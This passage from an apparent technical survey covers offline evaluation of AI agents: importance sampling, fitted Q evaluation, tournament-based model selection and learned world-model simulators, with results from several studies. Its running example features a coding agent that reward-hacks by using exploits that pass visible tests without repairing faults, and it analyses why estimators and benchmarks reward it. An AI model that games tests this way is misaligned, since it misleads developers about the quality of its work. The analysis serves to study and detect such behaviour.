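Agents that write text also have a coverage problem. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) took two small models working on software faults, interrupted their runs 30% of the way through, and let the other model continue from the same point. In about three quarters of these swaps, the next command differed from the one in the original run. When the same model continued, the next command differed in 35% of cases for one model and 6% for the other. The comparison counts any change in a command's text, so some of the different commands may have done the same thing. But importance sampling also uses the exact text, so it would still give such records weights far from 1 at the first step.

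Gonuguntla also tested the cruder practice of predicting the result of a swap, without any weights, from the second model's own logged run on the same task. A run counted as a success if its final change passed the benchmark's tests. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success. There were only five such cases because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks.

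Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the estimators by ranking models. They logged answers by Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 user-written prompts and used the log to rank five systems: the same model, a copy of it with a different random seed, a version with different instructions, a larger model, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. A quality score from GPT-5 served as the ground truth. Self-normalised importance sampling put only 38% of pairs in the right order, worse than the 50% expected by chance, and found the best system 9% of the time.

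Part of the trouble was probably that the computed token probabilities were unreliable. The copy should have had a weight of 1 on every record, which would make its effective sample size 100% of the log, but the actual figure was 26%. For the other candidates, it was below 1%. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights until the effective sample size exceeded 80%, and still got only 47% of pairs right. Smoothing spreads the weight over more records, but it cannot add answers that the logging model never wrote. For the three dissimilar candidates, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell in the range that would contain 90% of the candidate's own answers.

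Scoring new answers from each candidate with a cheap judge model, calibrated against some of the GPT-5 scores, ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The best doubly robust estimator also reached 94%, because it relied almost entirely on its predictions. If a developer can run the candidates and only the grading is expensive, old logs may add very little.

### Choosing what to log

A developer can choose a logging policy in advance to make later estimates more precise. Douglas and colleagues show that the best policy for evaluating a single known candidate takes each action with probability proportional to π(a|x)√μ(a, x), so it favours actions that the candidate takes often and that often succeed. With several possible candidates, the square root of the average of π² replaces π. In one of their simulations of a streaming service with 10,000 items to recommend, 1,000 records from a log concentrated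 on promising items were as informative as 100,000 from a log that chose at random. The ground truth in that simulation was a simulated probability that the user would play the item.

For the coding agents, the best log for estimating B's proxy score comes from an agent that exploits on 32% of tasks. The best log for estimating all four candidates' scores, weighted equally, comes from an agent that is careful on 57% of tasks, quick on 30% and exploiting on 13%. To follow this advice, the developer would have to deploy an agent that sometimes cheats, and would gain only a more precise estimate of a misleading score. If the log recorded true repairs instead, μ would be 0 for exploits and the formula would give them no share.

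### Matching by meaning instead of probability

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid token probabilities altogether. Their method takes a set of answers from an older model that people have labelled, a set of unlabelled answers from the new model, and some small language models that act as judges of both. A separate program turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method then uses optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another at the least total cost, to choose weights that make the labelled answers resemble the new ones. The estimate is

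average judge score of the new answers + Σ w (human label − judge score)

where the sum runs over the labelled answers and the weights add up to 1. Without the smoothing that Xiang and colleagues add for speed, the solution is simple. Each new answer gives an equal share of weight to the labelled answer nearest to it in meaning, and in effect borrows the judges' error on that answer.

In the tests on real data, the true value was a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer to an opponent's. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the method combined the judges' scores using a weighted average.

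| Model evaluated | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | Equal weights | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |

A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had errors of 0.153, 0.228 and 0.159 when it judged the answers alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the older estimators, because token probabilities were unavailable and Xiang and colleagues had to approximate the weights with a classifier. OTROPE was not equally dependable everywhere, and its error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a standard deviation of 0.077 across ten repetitions. An error of 0.1 is large if the candidates are close in performance. The study also evaluated one model at a time and did not test whether the method picks the best of several.

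Reward hacking may violate the method's main assumption, that the judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. If an exploit reads like a careful repair, the method would correct its score using genuine repairs, which the judges were right to approve, and the exploit would keep its high score. The method is more likely to catch exploits if the labelled set includes some that people have recognised, and if the embedding separates them from honest work. The human labels also record only preferences, and the GPT-4o update showed that users can prefer a model that serves them worse.

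### When users chose the model

Many logs come from services where users choose which model to use. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak model solves 80% and 40%. If 80% of the tasks users send to the strong model are hard and 80% of those they send to the weak one are easy, the logged success rates are 66% for the strong model and 72% for the weak one. Reweighting can correct this bias, called confounding, if the log records how hard each task was. Without that information, the comparison stays wrong however many records there are.

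Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three kinds of data to deal with it. One is the large confounded log. Another is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and records the outcomes. The third is replay, in which the developer runs every candidate on stored prompts to see what it would have produced. They prove that the experiment and the replay are enough. The experiment gives r*(x, m), the expected outcome when output m answers prompt x, and replay shows which outputs each candidate produces, so

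value of candidate a on prompt x = average of r*(x, m) over the outputs m that a produces

The log helps reduce noise afterwards. The proof requires that the experiment cover the kinds of output seen in replay, and that a user's unrecorded traits affect the output only through the prompt and the choice of model. The second condition fails in long conversations, because the user's reactions shape what the model does next.

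Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log to recommend a model for each new item, and measured the regret. They used real model outputs but built artificial logs and experiments by resampling. In one test, 20 models summarised 48 news articles, and a language model's scores for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness served as the ground truth. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised outcomes, regret was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 when the experiment was pooled with the log. With 200 randomised outcomes, regret was 0.0121 using the experiment alone, and adding the log no longer helped.

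The other test used proposed repairs for real software faults. The true reward combined whether the repair worked with how it looked, judged by its size, its locality and its focus on the reported issue. One method used the log to learn a compact description of each repair's appearance, then fitted the experimental outcomes to that description. It was among the best when appearance dominated the reward, but methods that used the logged outcomes directly did better once the weight on a working repair rose above about 0.25. The appearance statistics explained 35% of the variation in the reward when a working repair had no weight, and 8% when it had full weight.

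Here, a repair counts as working if it passes the benchmark's tests. Random assignment removes the bias caused by users' choices, but an experiment that records passed tests would still favour agent B over agent A.

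## Fitted value functions, and how offline estimates have ranked policies in tests

Importance sampling fails on long tasks because it multiplies one ratio per step. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids this by using logged data to learn a function that predicts, for any state and action, the total remaining reward if the candidate chooses every later action. The candidate's estimated value is the average prediction at the start of a task.

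### How fitted Q evaluation works

The log supplies single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The method also needs the candidate's policy π, but not the logging policy's probabilities. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the candidate from then on. The correct function satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = average of [r + Q(s′, π)]

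where Q(s′, π) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions the candidate might take in s′, and is zero once the task has ended. (This again leaves out the discounting of later rewards.) The procedure, which Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe in detail, solves the equation by repeated regression:

1. Start with a function Q₀ that is zero everywhere.
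2. For every logged step, compute the target r + Qₖ₋₁(s′, π).
3. Fit a model, usually a neural network, that predicts this target from s and a. Call it Qₖ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k reaches H, the number of steps the estimate should look ahead.
5. Average Q_H(s₁, π) over the starting states s₁ in the log.

Suppose a coding agent must locate a fault and then repair it. In the log, an older agent made quick repairs when the program had crashed and careful ones when it had printed a wrong answer. The candidate always repairs carefully. The log contains no crash followed by a careful repair, so importance sampling has no data to reweight for crashes. FQE can still produce an estimate if the state after the first step records only "fault located". The first regression gives a careful repair in that state a value of 0.8 and a quick one 0.5. The second passes the 0.8 back to the start of both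 kinds of task, so the candidate's estimate is 0.8.

Joining pieces of different records in this way lets the method use much more of the log. In the earlier case of 20 coin-toss decisions, only one record in a million matched the candidate throughout, but about half of the logged steps show the action it would have taken. This advantage depends on the state containing everything that affects what happens next. If careful repairs work less often on crashes, the estimate of 0.8 is too high, and an evaluator could not detect the error from this log.

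In the running example of four coding agents, each task involves a single decision, so FQE reduces to one regression of passed tests on actions. If the log contains no exploits, the estimates depend on a guess, q, at the value of an exploit, as they did with the doubly robust estimator. B's estimate is again 0.56 + 0.3q, and D's is 0.72 + 0.1q.

| Value assigned to exploits | A | B | C | D | Highest estimate |
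|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.77 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | A, B and D tie |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.81 | B |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.82 | B |

The ranking of all four agents is correct when q is below 0.8, and the order of A, D and B reverses when q is above 0.8. A regression could naturally produce a value of 0.8 if an exploit looks like a careful repair, so small fitting errors could determine whether the ranking is correct.

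### Choosing the estimator is a second selection problem

FQE needs its own settings, such as the size of the network, the learning rate, the loss function and the number of rounds. Different settings can produce different rankings of the same candidates, and the developer has no true values to check the rankings against. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used one default configuration throughout and called the choice of settings an open problem. They found that the ranking was not very sensitive to how long FQE trained, although on one task the estimates for one kind of policy eventually diverged.

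An obvious check is how well each fitted function satisfies the Bellman equation on fresh data. The simplest version squares the gap between Q(s, a) and the target r + Q(s′, π) at every logged step and takes the average. Randomness in the environment spoils this check, because

average squared gap = (Q − average target)² + variance of the target

Only the first term measures error in Q. Separating the two terms requires at least two independent outcomes from the same state and action, but a log usually has only one. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

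A wrong value function can have a smaller average squared gap than the right one, where the gap is between the function's value at each step and its value at the next step, or the final result at the last step. Suppose half of all tasks turn out to be easy once the agent has read the code, and half turn out to be impossible. The agent passes all the easy ones and none of the others. The correct function is 0.5 at the start, then 1 for easy tasks and 0 for impossible ones. Its squared gap is 0.25 at the first step and zero at the second, for an average of 0.125. A blurred function that is 0.5 at the start, then 0.75 for easy tasks and 0.25 for impossible ones, has a squared gap of 0.0625 at both steps. Its average is half the correct function's, even though its values are wrong for every task once the agent has read the code.

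**BVFT.** *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) turned a theoretical method, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), into a practical one. BVFT compares fitted functions in pairs. To compare Qᵢ and Qⱼ, it sorts the logged steps into groups in which both functions are roughly constant, then averages the targets within each group, which cancels most of the randomness. The error of Qᵢ against Qⱼ is the root-mean-square difference between Qᵢ and these group averages. Each function's score is its largest error against any other function, and BVFT selects the function with the lowest score.

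In the example above, the groups are the start, the easy tasks and the impossible tasks. The correct function matches every group average, so its error is zero. The blurred function is off by 0.25 in two of the three groups, so it ranks below the correct one.

The basic guarantee assumes that the correct function is among those compared, which the theory can relax somewhat, and that the log covers every state and action. The method has one setting, the width of the groups. Zhang and Jiang noticed that when each group holds a single step, the score turns back into the flawed squared gap, which is too high. When the groups are too wide, rounding errors raise the score. Zhang and Jiang therefore try several widths and keep the one with the lowest score.

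They tested this on five Atari video games and four simple control problems, each time choosing among 10 or 15 candidates. BVFT almost always beat the squared gap by a wide margin, and on some tasks it needed a twentieth of the data that FQE needed. It did worse on tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. BVFT looks for the value function of the best possible policy, and training on such tasks often produces functions that are far from it. A variant, BVFT-PE, instead looks for a policy with a high value and a function that describes that policy correctly. The developer can run FQE with many settings and use BVFT-PE to choose among the results.

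**LSTD-Tournament.** Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, propose a simpler score for m fitted functions that all describe the same candidate:

score of Qᵢ = largest value over k of | average of Qₖ(s, a) × (Qᵢ(s, a) − r − Qᵢ(s′, π)) |

The gap in brackets is not squared, so random variation averages out. A plain average of the gaps would be zero for the blurred function above, because its errors on easy and impossible tasks cancel. Multiplying the gaps by the values of the competing functions prevents this. With the correct function as Qₖ, easy tasks have a weight of one and impossible tasks a weight of zero, so the blurred function scores 0.0625. The correct function scores zero against any competitor.

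This method also assumes that the correct function is among those compared. Its coverage condition requires a small matrix, computed from the values of two functions along the logged steps, to be safely invertible. Under these assumptions, the data needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the candidate's estimated value. For BVFT the rate is 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 4 times as much data with this method and 16 times as much with BVFT.

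Pai Liu and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They built 15 versions of the simulator with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of random noise, and treated one version as the real world. From 3,200 logged steps, each method had to pick the version that best predicted a given policy's return. Some other methods occasionally did better than LSTD-Tournament, but they failed badly when the researchers treated a different version as real. BVFT mostly made the same choices as the squared gap, as its theory predicts when the log is too small to fill the groups. All the methods became less accurate when no version matched reality, and most did when the log had little in common with the policy. The tests covered only one simulated robot, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

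Both methods make FQE more accurate about the logged reward, but neither guards against choosing agent B. If the log contains exploits, the best-fitting function correctly predicts that they pass the tests. If it contains none, two functions that differ only in the value they assign to an exploit get the same score under either method, because the scores depend only on logged steps. Yet one of these functions may rank A first and the other B.

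### Rankings are good when candidates stay close to the log

The large comparisons of estimators date from 2020 to 2022, and their candidate agents control simulated robots, play video games or treat simulated patients. These comparisons show how well the estimators work in favourable conditions. Language-model agents are probably a harder case, because their state is an entire transcript, which rarely repeats.

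Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of several simulated control tasks, the hardest of which was steering a humanoid from its own camera images. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value. For two training methods that keep a policy close to the logged behaviour, FQE's estimates had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the true values on most tasks. The third method, D4PG, lets a policy move freely towards actions with high estimated value. On the humanoid tasks, FQE's rank correlation was low both for the D4PG policies and for all 256 policies together.

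On the humanoid tasks, the value estimates from training made the D4PG policies look like the best when they were the worst, because a policy that maximises an estimate will find the actions that the estimate overrates. Refitting the estimates with FQE, with the policy held fixed, removed much of the exaggeration but left D4PG overrated on these tasks. This resembles reward hacking, except that the policy exploits an error in the estimate of the reward. Running the policy in the environment exposes that error, but an agent that exploits the reward itself, as B does, scores well there too.

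*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) used two collections of tasks to measure how much a candidate policy's closeness to the logged data matters. Its benchmark, DOPE, has between 10 and 96 policies per task and runs each for at least 1,000 episodes to establish its true value. In RL Unplugged, the logs come from agents recorded throughout their training, and the candidates learned from those same logs. In D4RL, the logs come from sources such as human operators, random behaviour or a single expert, and most of the candidates learned separately by trial and error. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL.

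The second situation is closer to a developer's, because the logs come from an older agent and the new candidates learned elsewhere, perhaps with different rewards. Fu and colleagues also found that using a different log for the same robot changed the results considerably, and that no estimator was robust to this.

FQE may be unreliable even for policies that stay close to the data. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2026; preprint 2023), Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues tested FQE on two Atari games. They trained 90 policies with conservative Q-learning, a method designed to avoid overvaluing actions missing from the log, and ran FQE on five logs. The estimates had little relation to the policies' true scores. The logs came from a standard collection meant for training, so they weren't chosen to make FQE fail.

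### No estimator wins everywhere

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of experiments with 33 estimators in eight environments. They counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best. MAGIC, which uses a doubly robust estimate for part of each record and FQE for the rest, ranked first, at 30.0% of conditions. FQE alone came second, at 23.7%. In Enduro, a racing game with episodes of 1,000 steps, neither FQE nor any other method that fits a model or value function convincingly beat the average return in the log, which does not depend on the candidate policy.

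The study also suggests that task length, which usually gets the emphasis, can matter less than how much the candidate differs from the logging policy. When tasks were short and the policies similar, lengthening the tasks made the estimates about 10 times worse, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times worse. However, Voloshin and colleagues measured the error in each estimate and did not test rankings. An estimator that overstates every candidate's value by the same amount would do badly in their study but still rank the candidates correctly.

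Tang and Wiens tested how well offline estimates rank policies, using a simulator of patients with sepsis. Each patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes, and a policy chooses among eight combinations of antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation for up to 20 steps. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. The logged data covered 10,000 simulated patients whose treatments were chosen at random. The 96 candidate policies came from one training method, run with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths.

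| Estimator | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of the patients | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, using FQE's predictions | 0.64 |

The doubly robust estimator ranked candidates worse than either of the methods it combines, and the policy it chose was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best on the scale from −1 to 1. Its theoretical guarantee covers only bias, so the weights can still add a lot of noise. The value estimates left over from training had a rank correlation below 0.3.

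FQE needs more computation than importance sampling because it has to start afresh for every candidate. With 96 candidates and 20 rounds each, it requires 1,920 regressions over the log, which took more computation than training the policies. Importance sampling needs only one fitted model, of the logging policy, however many candidates there are. Tang and Wiens therefore used importance sampling to narrow the candidates to 24, then ranked those with FQE. This worked as well as running FQE on all 96, or slightly better, with about a quarter of the computation, but it was less reliable with only 500 logged patients.

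Results in DOPE were more mixed. FQE and learned models clearly beat importance sampling on the first collection of tasks. On the second, one version of FQE had the lowest regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had higher rank correlations. In maze tasks with a four-legged robot, only importance sampling kept a rank correlation above zero. Two versions of FQE with different loss functions and networks also gave noticeably different results on some tasks. When the version from Paine and colleagues failed, it severely overestimated poor policies, which is the worst kind of error for a developer who deploys the top-ranked policy.

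An average across tasks also hides the tasks on which an estimator tends to rank worse policies above better ones. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) compared a new method with existing estimators on 12 tasks, and each of those estimators had a negative rank correlation on at least one task. A developer has only one task and cannot tell in advance whether an estimator will have a negative correlation on it.

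### Choosing at random as a comparison

Rank correlations from these studies probably overstate how well the estimators would rank the candidates in a real deployment decision, because the pools are so varied. Many of DOPE's pools consist of 11 snapshots from a single training run, ranging from random behaviour to expert performance. The sepsis candidates include policies trained for one round and others trained for 32. In the sepsis study, importance sampling gave very noisy estimates but separated policies with positive values from those with negative ones, and this alone accounted for much of its rank correlation of 0.74. Developers rarely consider deploying a barely trained agent, so their candidates are all fairly good and the differences that matter are small.

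Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, compared offline selection methods with a more demanding baseline, choosing policies at random. They measured how good the best chosen policy would be if a developer could try only a limited number in the real environment. When that number was small, random choice was competitive with the offline methods they tested. The best method also depended on how many policies the developer could try.

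Their results suggest that the choice of training method can matter more than the choice of estimator. On the hopping robot, policies trained by simple imitation of the log scored 1,794 on average, against 1,773 for those trained by conservative Q-learning. The best conservative policy scored 2,832, far above the best imitator's 2,179, but a developer would have to identify it first. The best of four randomly chosen conservative policies scored only 2,161 on average. The comparison is uneven because it used 30 settings for one method and 3 for the other, but imitation also did well in further tests with equal numbers. A developer who cannot rank candidates reliably may do better with a training method that gives consistently decent results.

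With the four coding agents, picking at random does better than using a good estimator. The agents' average true value is 0.645, so a random pick has an expected regret of 0.155, compared with 0.24 for picking the agent with the highest proxy score.

### When offline selection needs too much data

Vincent Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking the best candidate is as hard as estimating every candidate's value, even though the developer needs only the order.

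Their proof turns any selection method into a method for estimating values. Given a policy of unknown value, it constructs a new task with one extra decision at the start. One candidate accepts a fixed reward and stops. The other declines it and follows the policy through the original task. If the selection method picks the second candidate, the policy is worth more than the fixed reward, give or take the permitted error. Raising or lowering the reward and repeating the comparison halves the remaining range each time, so seven comparisons locate a pass rate to within one percentage point. If selection needed much less data than evaluation, this procedure would let evaluation use much less data too, which contradicts known results.

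In the worst case, a task with A possible actions, H steps and a permitted error of ε requires on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² logged episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 2 actions, 20 steps and an error of 0.1, that is about 50 million episodes. Selection is trivial in some other cases, such as when all the candidates are equally good, though evaluating them may still be hard.

FQE needs only a manageable amount of data if the log covers what every candidate would do and the regression model is flexible enough to represent the functions it has to fit. Under these conditions, the number of candidates matters little, because the data required typically grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the number of candidates and the permitted chance of failure. At a 5% chance of failure, going from 4 candidates to 100 multiplies the data required by about 1.7.

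Vincent Liu and colleagues also analyse selection by Bellman error, the first term in the formula for the squared gap. Selecting this way generally requires stronger assumptions than FQE but can need less data when they hold. Their method, IBES, estimates the Bellman error with an extra regression, and the developer can choose that regression's settings by cross-validation, which checks predictions on held-out data. There is no equally simple way to choose FQE's settings.

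In the running example, a log that covers everything B does must contain exploits. If the logged reward is passing tests, FQE will rank B first. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns only the logged reward.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All these benchmarks calculate true values from the same reward that the log records. Paine and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Voloshin and colleagues ran each policy in its environment and added up the task's reward. Tang and Wiens calculated the value exactly from the simulator's rules. This design suits testing whether an estimator can predict the reward a policy would earn if it were run. It cannot show whether the estimator would choose well among candidates that differ in how much they exploit that reward, because a candidate that exploits it counts as a good one.

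An estimator that recovered the four coding agents' proxy scores exactly would have a rank correlation of 1 and a regret of 0 under the rules of these benchmarks. Measured against the agents' true values, it would have a rank correlation of 0.2 and a regret of 0.24.

A benchmark could close this gap by keeping two rewards in the simulator, a flawed one that goes into the log and a true one that only the researchers see. Research on reward hacking already uses such pairs, including the traffic simulation and the reward-model experiments described earlier. Adding a second reward to DOPE's existing policies would probably not be enough, because they were not trained on a flawed reward and few would have learned to exploit one. The candidate policies would have to be trained on the flawed reward, using methods and durations varied enough that some learned to exploit it and others did not.

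## Running candidates in a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts the agent's next observation, whereas fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicts how much reward will follow an action. The developer trains the simulator on the logged steps and then runs each candidate inside it. The candidate picks an action, the simulator produces the next observation and a reward, and this repeats until the task ends. The candidate's estimated value is its total predicted reward, averaged over many simulated runs. The developer can use one simulator for every candidate but has to fit FQE again for each.

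### Errors in the simulator and errors in the reward

A candidate's simulated score can be wrong in two ways:

simulated score − true value = (simulated score − real proxy score) + (real proxy score − true value)

The first bracket is the simulator's error and the second is the proxy bias. Suppose the developer of the four coding agents trains a simulator to predict whether a change will pass the visible tests. Its predictions are accurate for careful repairs and exploits, but it gives quick repairs a 90% chance of passing when the true chance is 50%.

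| Agent | Simulated score | Score on the real tests | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

C ranks first because of the simulator's error. If C was trained inside this simulator, it may have learned to make quick repairs because of that error. Running C on the real tests would expose the error, but running B on them would only confirm its score of 0.86, since exploits do pass those tests. A better simulator would therefore rank B first and C last.

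*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a simulator as exploitable on a set of policies if it ranks two of them in the opposite order to reality under the same reward. The definition is modelled on Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The paper proves that a flawed reward in the real environment could produce any such reversal, but that a flawed simulator cannot produce every reversal a flawed reward can. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and each policy always repeats one action, errors in predicting what happens next cannot change the ranking, but a flawed reward can.

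### Language models as simulators

For agents that read and write text, the simulator can itself be a language model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on transcripts of GPT-4o at work in several text environments. In SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments, it predicted the next observation and reward exactly 98.6% of the time. Whole runs were less reliable:

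| Agent | Success in the simulator | Success in the real game | Simulated actions replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 50.0% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.6% | 66.0% | 58.0% |

A developer who chose between these two agents by simulation would have picked the one whose real success rate was 29 points lower. Across all seven agents tested, the rank correlation between simulated and real success was 0.68. For the last column, the researchers replayed each agent's simulator actions in the real game, and this ranked the two agents correctly. But the check needs access to the real environment and uses that environment's own success signal, so it can reveal errors in the simulator but not in the reward.

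Simulators of this kind can overstate how well weak agents perform. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a very small model on 200 tasks from a text adventure. The model solved none in the actual game but 85 in a simulator trained in the usual way. GPT-5 solved all 200 in both.

Simulators are usually trained to produce text that resembles the real text, but similar text can still miss the one detail that matters. A shop page scored 0.97 on a standard similarity measure after Huang and colleagues deleted the product an agent was looking for, but 0.86 when they deleted irrelevant products instead. They therefore trained the simulator to produce pages that make a reference agent as likely to take the logged next action as the real page does. This cut the small model's false successes from 85 to 19.

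Coding agents may be hard to simulate because their work is mostly changing files. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading language models as simulators and found them markedly less accurate on actions that change the environment's state than on those that don't.

### ADWM

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADWM, a simulator that generates compressed observations rather than text. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a short list of numbers. After the candidate picks an action, a diffusion model generates the next compressed observation by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages. An adapter turns this into input that the candidate's language model can read, and the candidate picks its next action. Earlier diffusion simulators, designed for robots,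 generated a whole run at once, including the actions. That cannot work here because a language-model agent has to read each observation before it can respond.

Three factors determine the probability of the next observation o′, given the history h and the action a:

probability of o′ ∝ p(o′|h) × p(a|o′, h)^ω × C(o′)^η

- p(o′|h) is the probability of the observation after such a history, whatever the action. It keeps the simulation close to the log.
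- p(a|o′, h) measures how strongly the observation points back to the action just taken. After a click on a product, it favours that product's page.
- C(o′) favours observations from which the logged style of behaviour continues with actions that the candidate would also be likely to take.

The exponents ω and η set the strength of the last two factors. When ω = 1, the product of the first two factors is the probability of o′ after action a, by Bayes' rule. If the model is perfect, the third factor is unnecessary, because a website's response to a click does not depend on what the visitor will do later. The paper argues that the third factor makes the simulation match the candidate's real behaviour exactly, but its proof multiplies by the candidate's action probabilities and omits the division by the logging policy's.

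The mistake could matter for a candidate that hacks. Suppose half of all faults are clear and half are obscure. The older agent in the log repaired both kinds carefully, except for 1% of the obscure ones, where it used an exploit. B repairs clear faults carefully but uses exploits on 60% of obscure ones, or 30% of all tasks. With the third factor at full strength, B would face an obscure fault in only 29% of simulated runs, because B and the older agent act alike on clear ones. B would then use exploits on 17% of simulated tasks and score 0.83 in simulation instead of 0.86. The factor may still help an imperfect model in practice by keeping runs close to familiar data. Removing it cut ADWM's rank correlation on a shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30.

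The reward head is a small network that predicts the reward from the new observation and the history. Another network predicts whether the task has ended. ADWM adds up the predicted rewards in each run and averages the totals across runs. One version of the paper's appendix lists a different calculation, which scores a run by its closest resemblance to successful logged runs. Both calculations rely on the logged rewards to define success. In one logged run, a user wanted a purple shirt in size x-small. The agent bought a shirt that came in neither that colour nor that size, and the environment awarded 0.73 out of 1 for a partial match. A reward head that learned this perfectly would give similar credit to any candidate that bought the first rough match it found.

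Kaixuan Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and shopping, all in text. For each of five tests, they made five candidates from a published agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. A sixth test pooled the candidates from two question-answering agents, for ten in total. The logs came from other models, and the researchers measured the true values with real runs.

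| Estimator | Average rank correlation | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Predicted reward of the logged runs | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so it is unsurprising that the methods using them failed. The FQE baseline was weak because it assumed that the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its estimates hardly depended on what the agent would actually do.

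These pools are too easy to show much about how well a method chooses between serious candidates. In the five single-agent tests, ranking the candidates by how few random actions they contain gives an average correlation of 0.93, against 0.82 for ADWM. The researchers knew of this problem with FQE, whose standard version scored about 0.9 on every test just because its estimates fall as randomness rises, and they modified it to remove the effect. ADWM's results also varied with the random seed. On one household test, single seeds gave correlations from −0.50 to 1.00, and the reported 0.80 came from averaging the estimates over five seeds before computing the correlation. On the other household test, real success ranged from 0% to 15%, while the estimates all lay between 0.54 and 0.55.

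As in the FQE benchmarks, the true values came from the environment's own reward, so these tests measure only how well ADWM handles simulator error.

### When a wrong simulator still ranks correctly

Simulated values as poor as ADWM's can still give a correct ranking, because ranking depends only on the difference between two candidates' errors. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* traces that difference back to single steps. The simulator's error at one step is

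b = (real reward − predicted reward) + γ × (expected simulated value after the real response − expected simulated value after the simulated response)

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. A candidate's real value minus its simulated value equals the average of b over the steps it takes in the real environment, divided by 1 − γ.

Now suppose that two candidates' step errors stay within ε₁ and ε₂ of a shared pattern c. Then

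error in the simulated gap ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂ + range of c × T) / (1 − γ)

where T, between 0 and 1, measures how much the situations and actions of the two candidates differ. Take γ = 0.9 and a simulator that undervalues every step by 0.02 to 0.04, so that c has a range of 0.02. If ε₁ and ε₂ are 0.001 and T is 0.1, each candidate's value is too low by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, but the gap between them is wrong by at most 0.04. A simulated lead of more than 0.04 would therefore be real. The regret from choosing the candidate with the highest simulated score is also no larger than the bound for one pair, the chosen candidate and the truly best one.

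A developer cannot compute this bound from the simulator alone, because it depends on how the real environment responds. But the bound suggests that checkpoints from a single training run should be easier to rank than unrelated agents. The paper's experiments only partly support this. They used 45 policies for a simulated walking robot and 45 for a running one, produced by three training methods. For the walker, the simulator ranked 4.4% of pairs from the same run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs that differed in seed. For the runner, errors cancelled no better within a run than between runs.

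Simulators that generate video for robot policies make errors that vary with the policy's skill. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional simulator, while a comparison model underrated the three strongest by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models overrated weak policies by showing failed grasps as successes. The line fitted to their results would give a policy that always fails a success rate of about 9%. Both errors narrow the simulated gap between good and bad candidates. The ranking may still be correct when candidates differ widely in skill, but close candidates become harder to tell apart.

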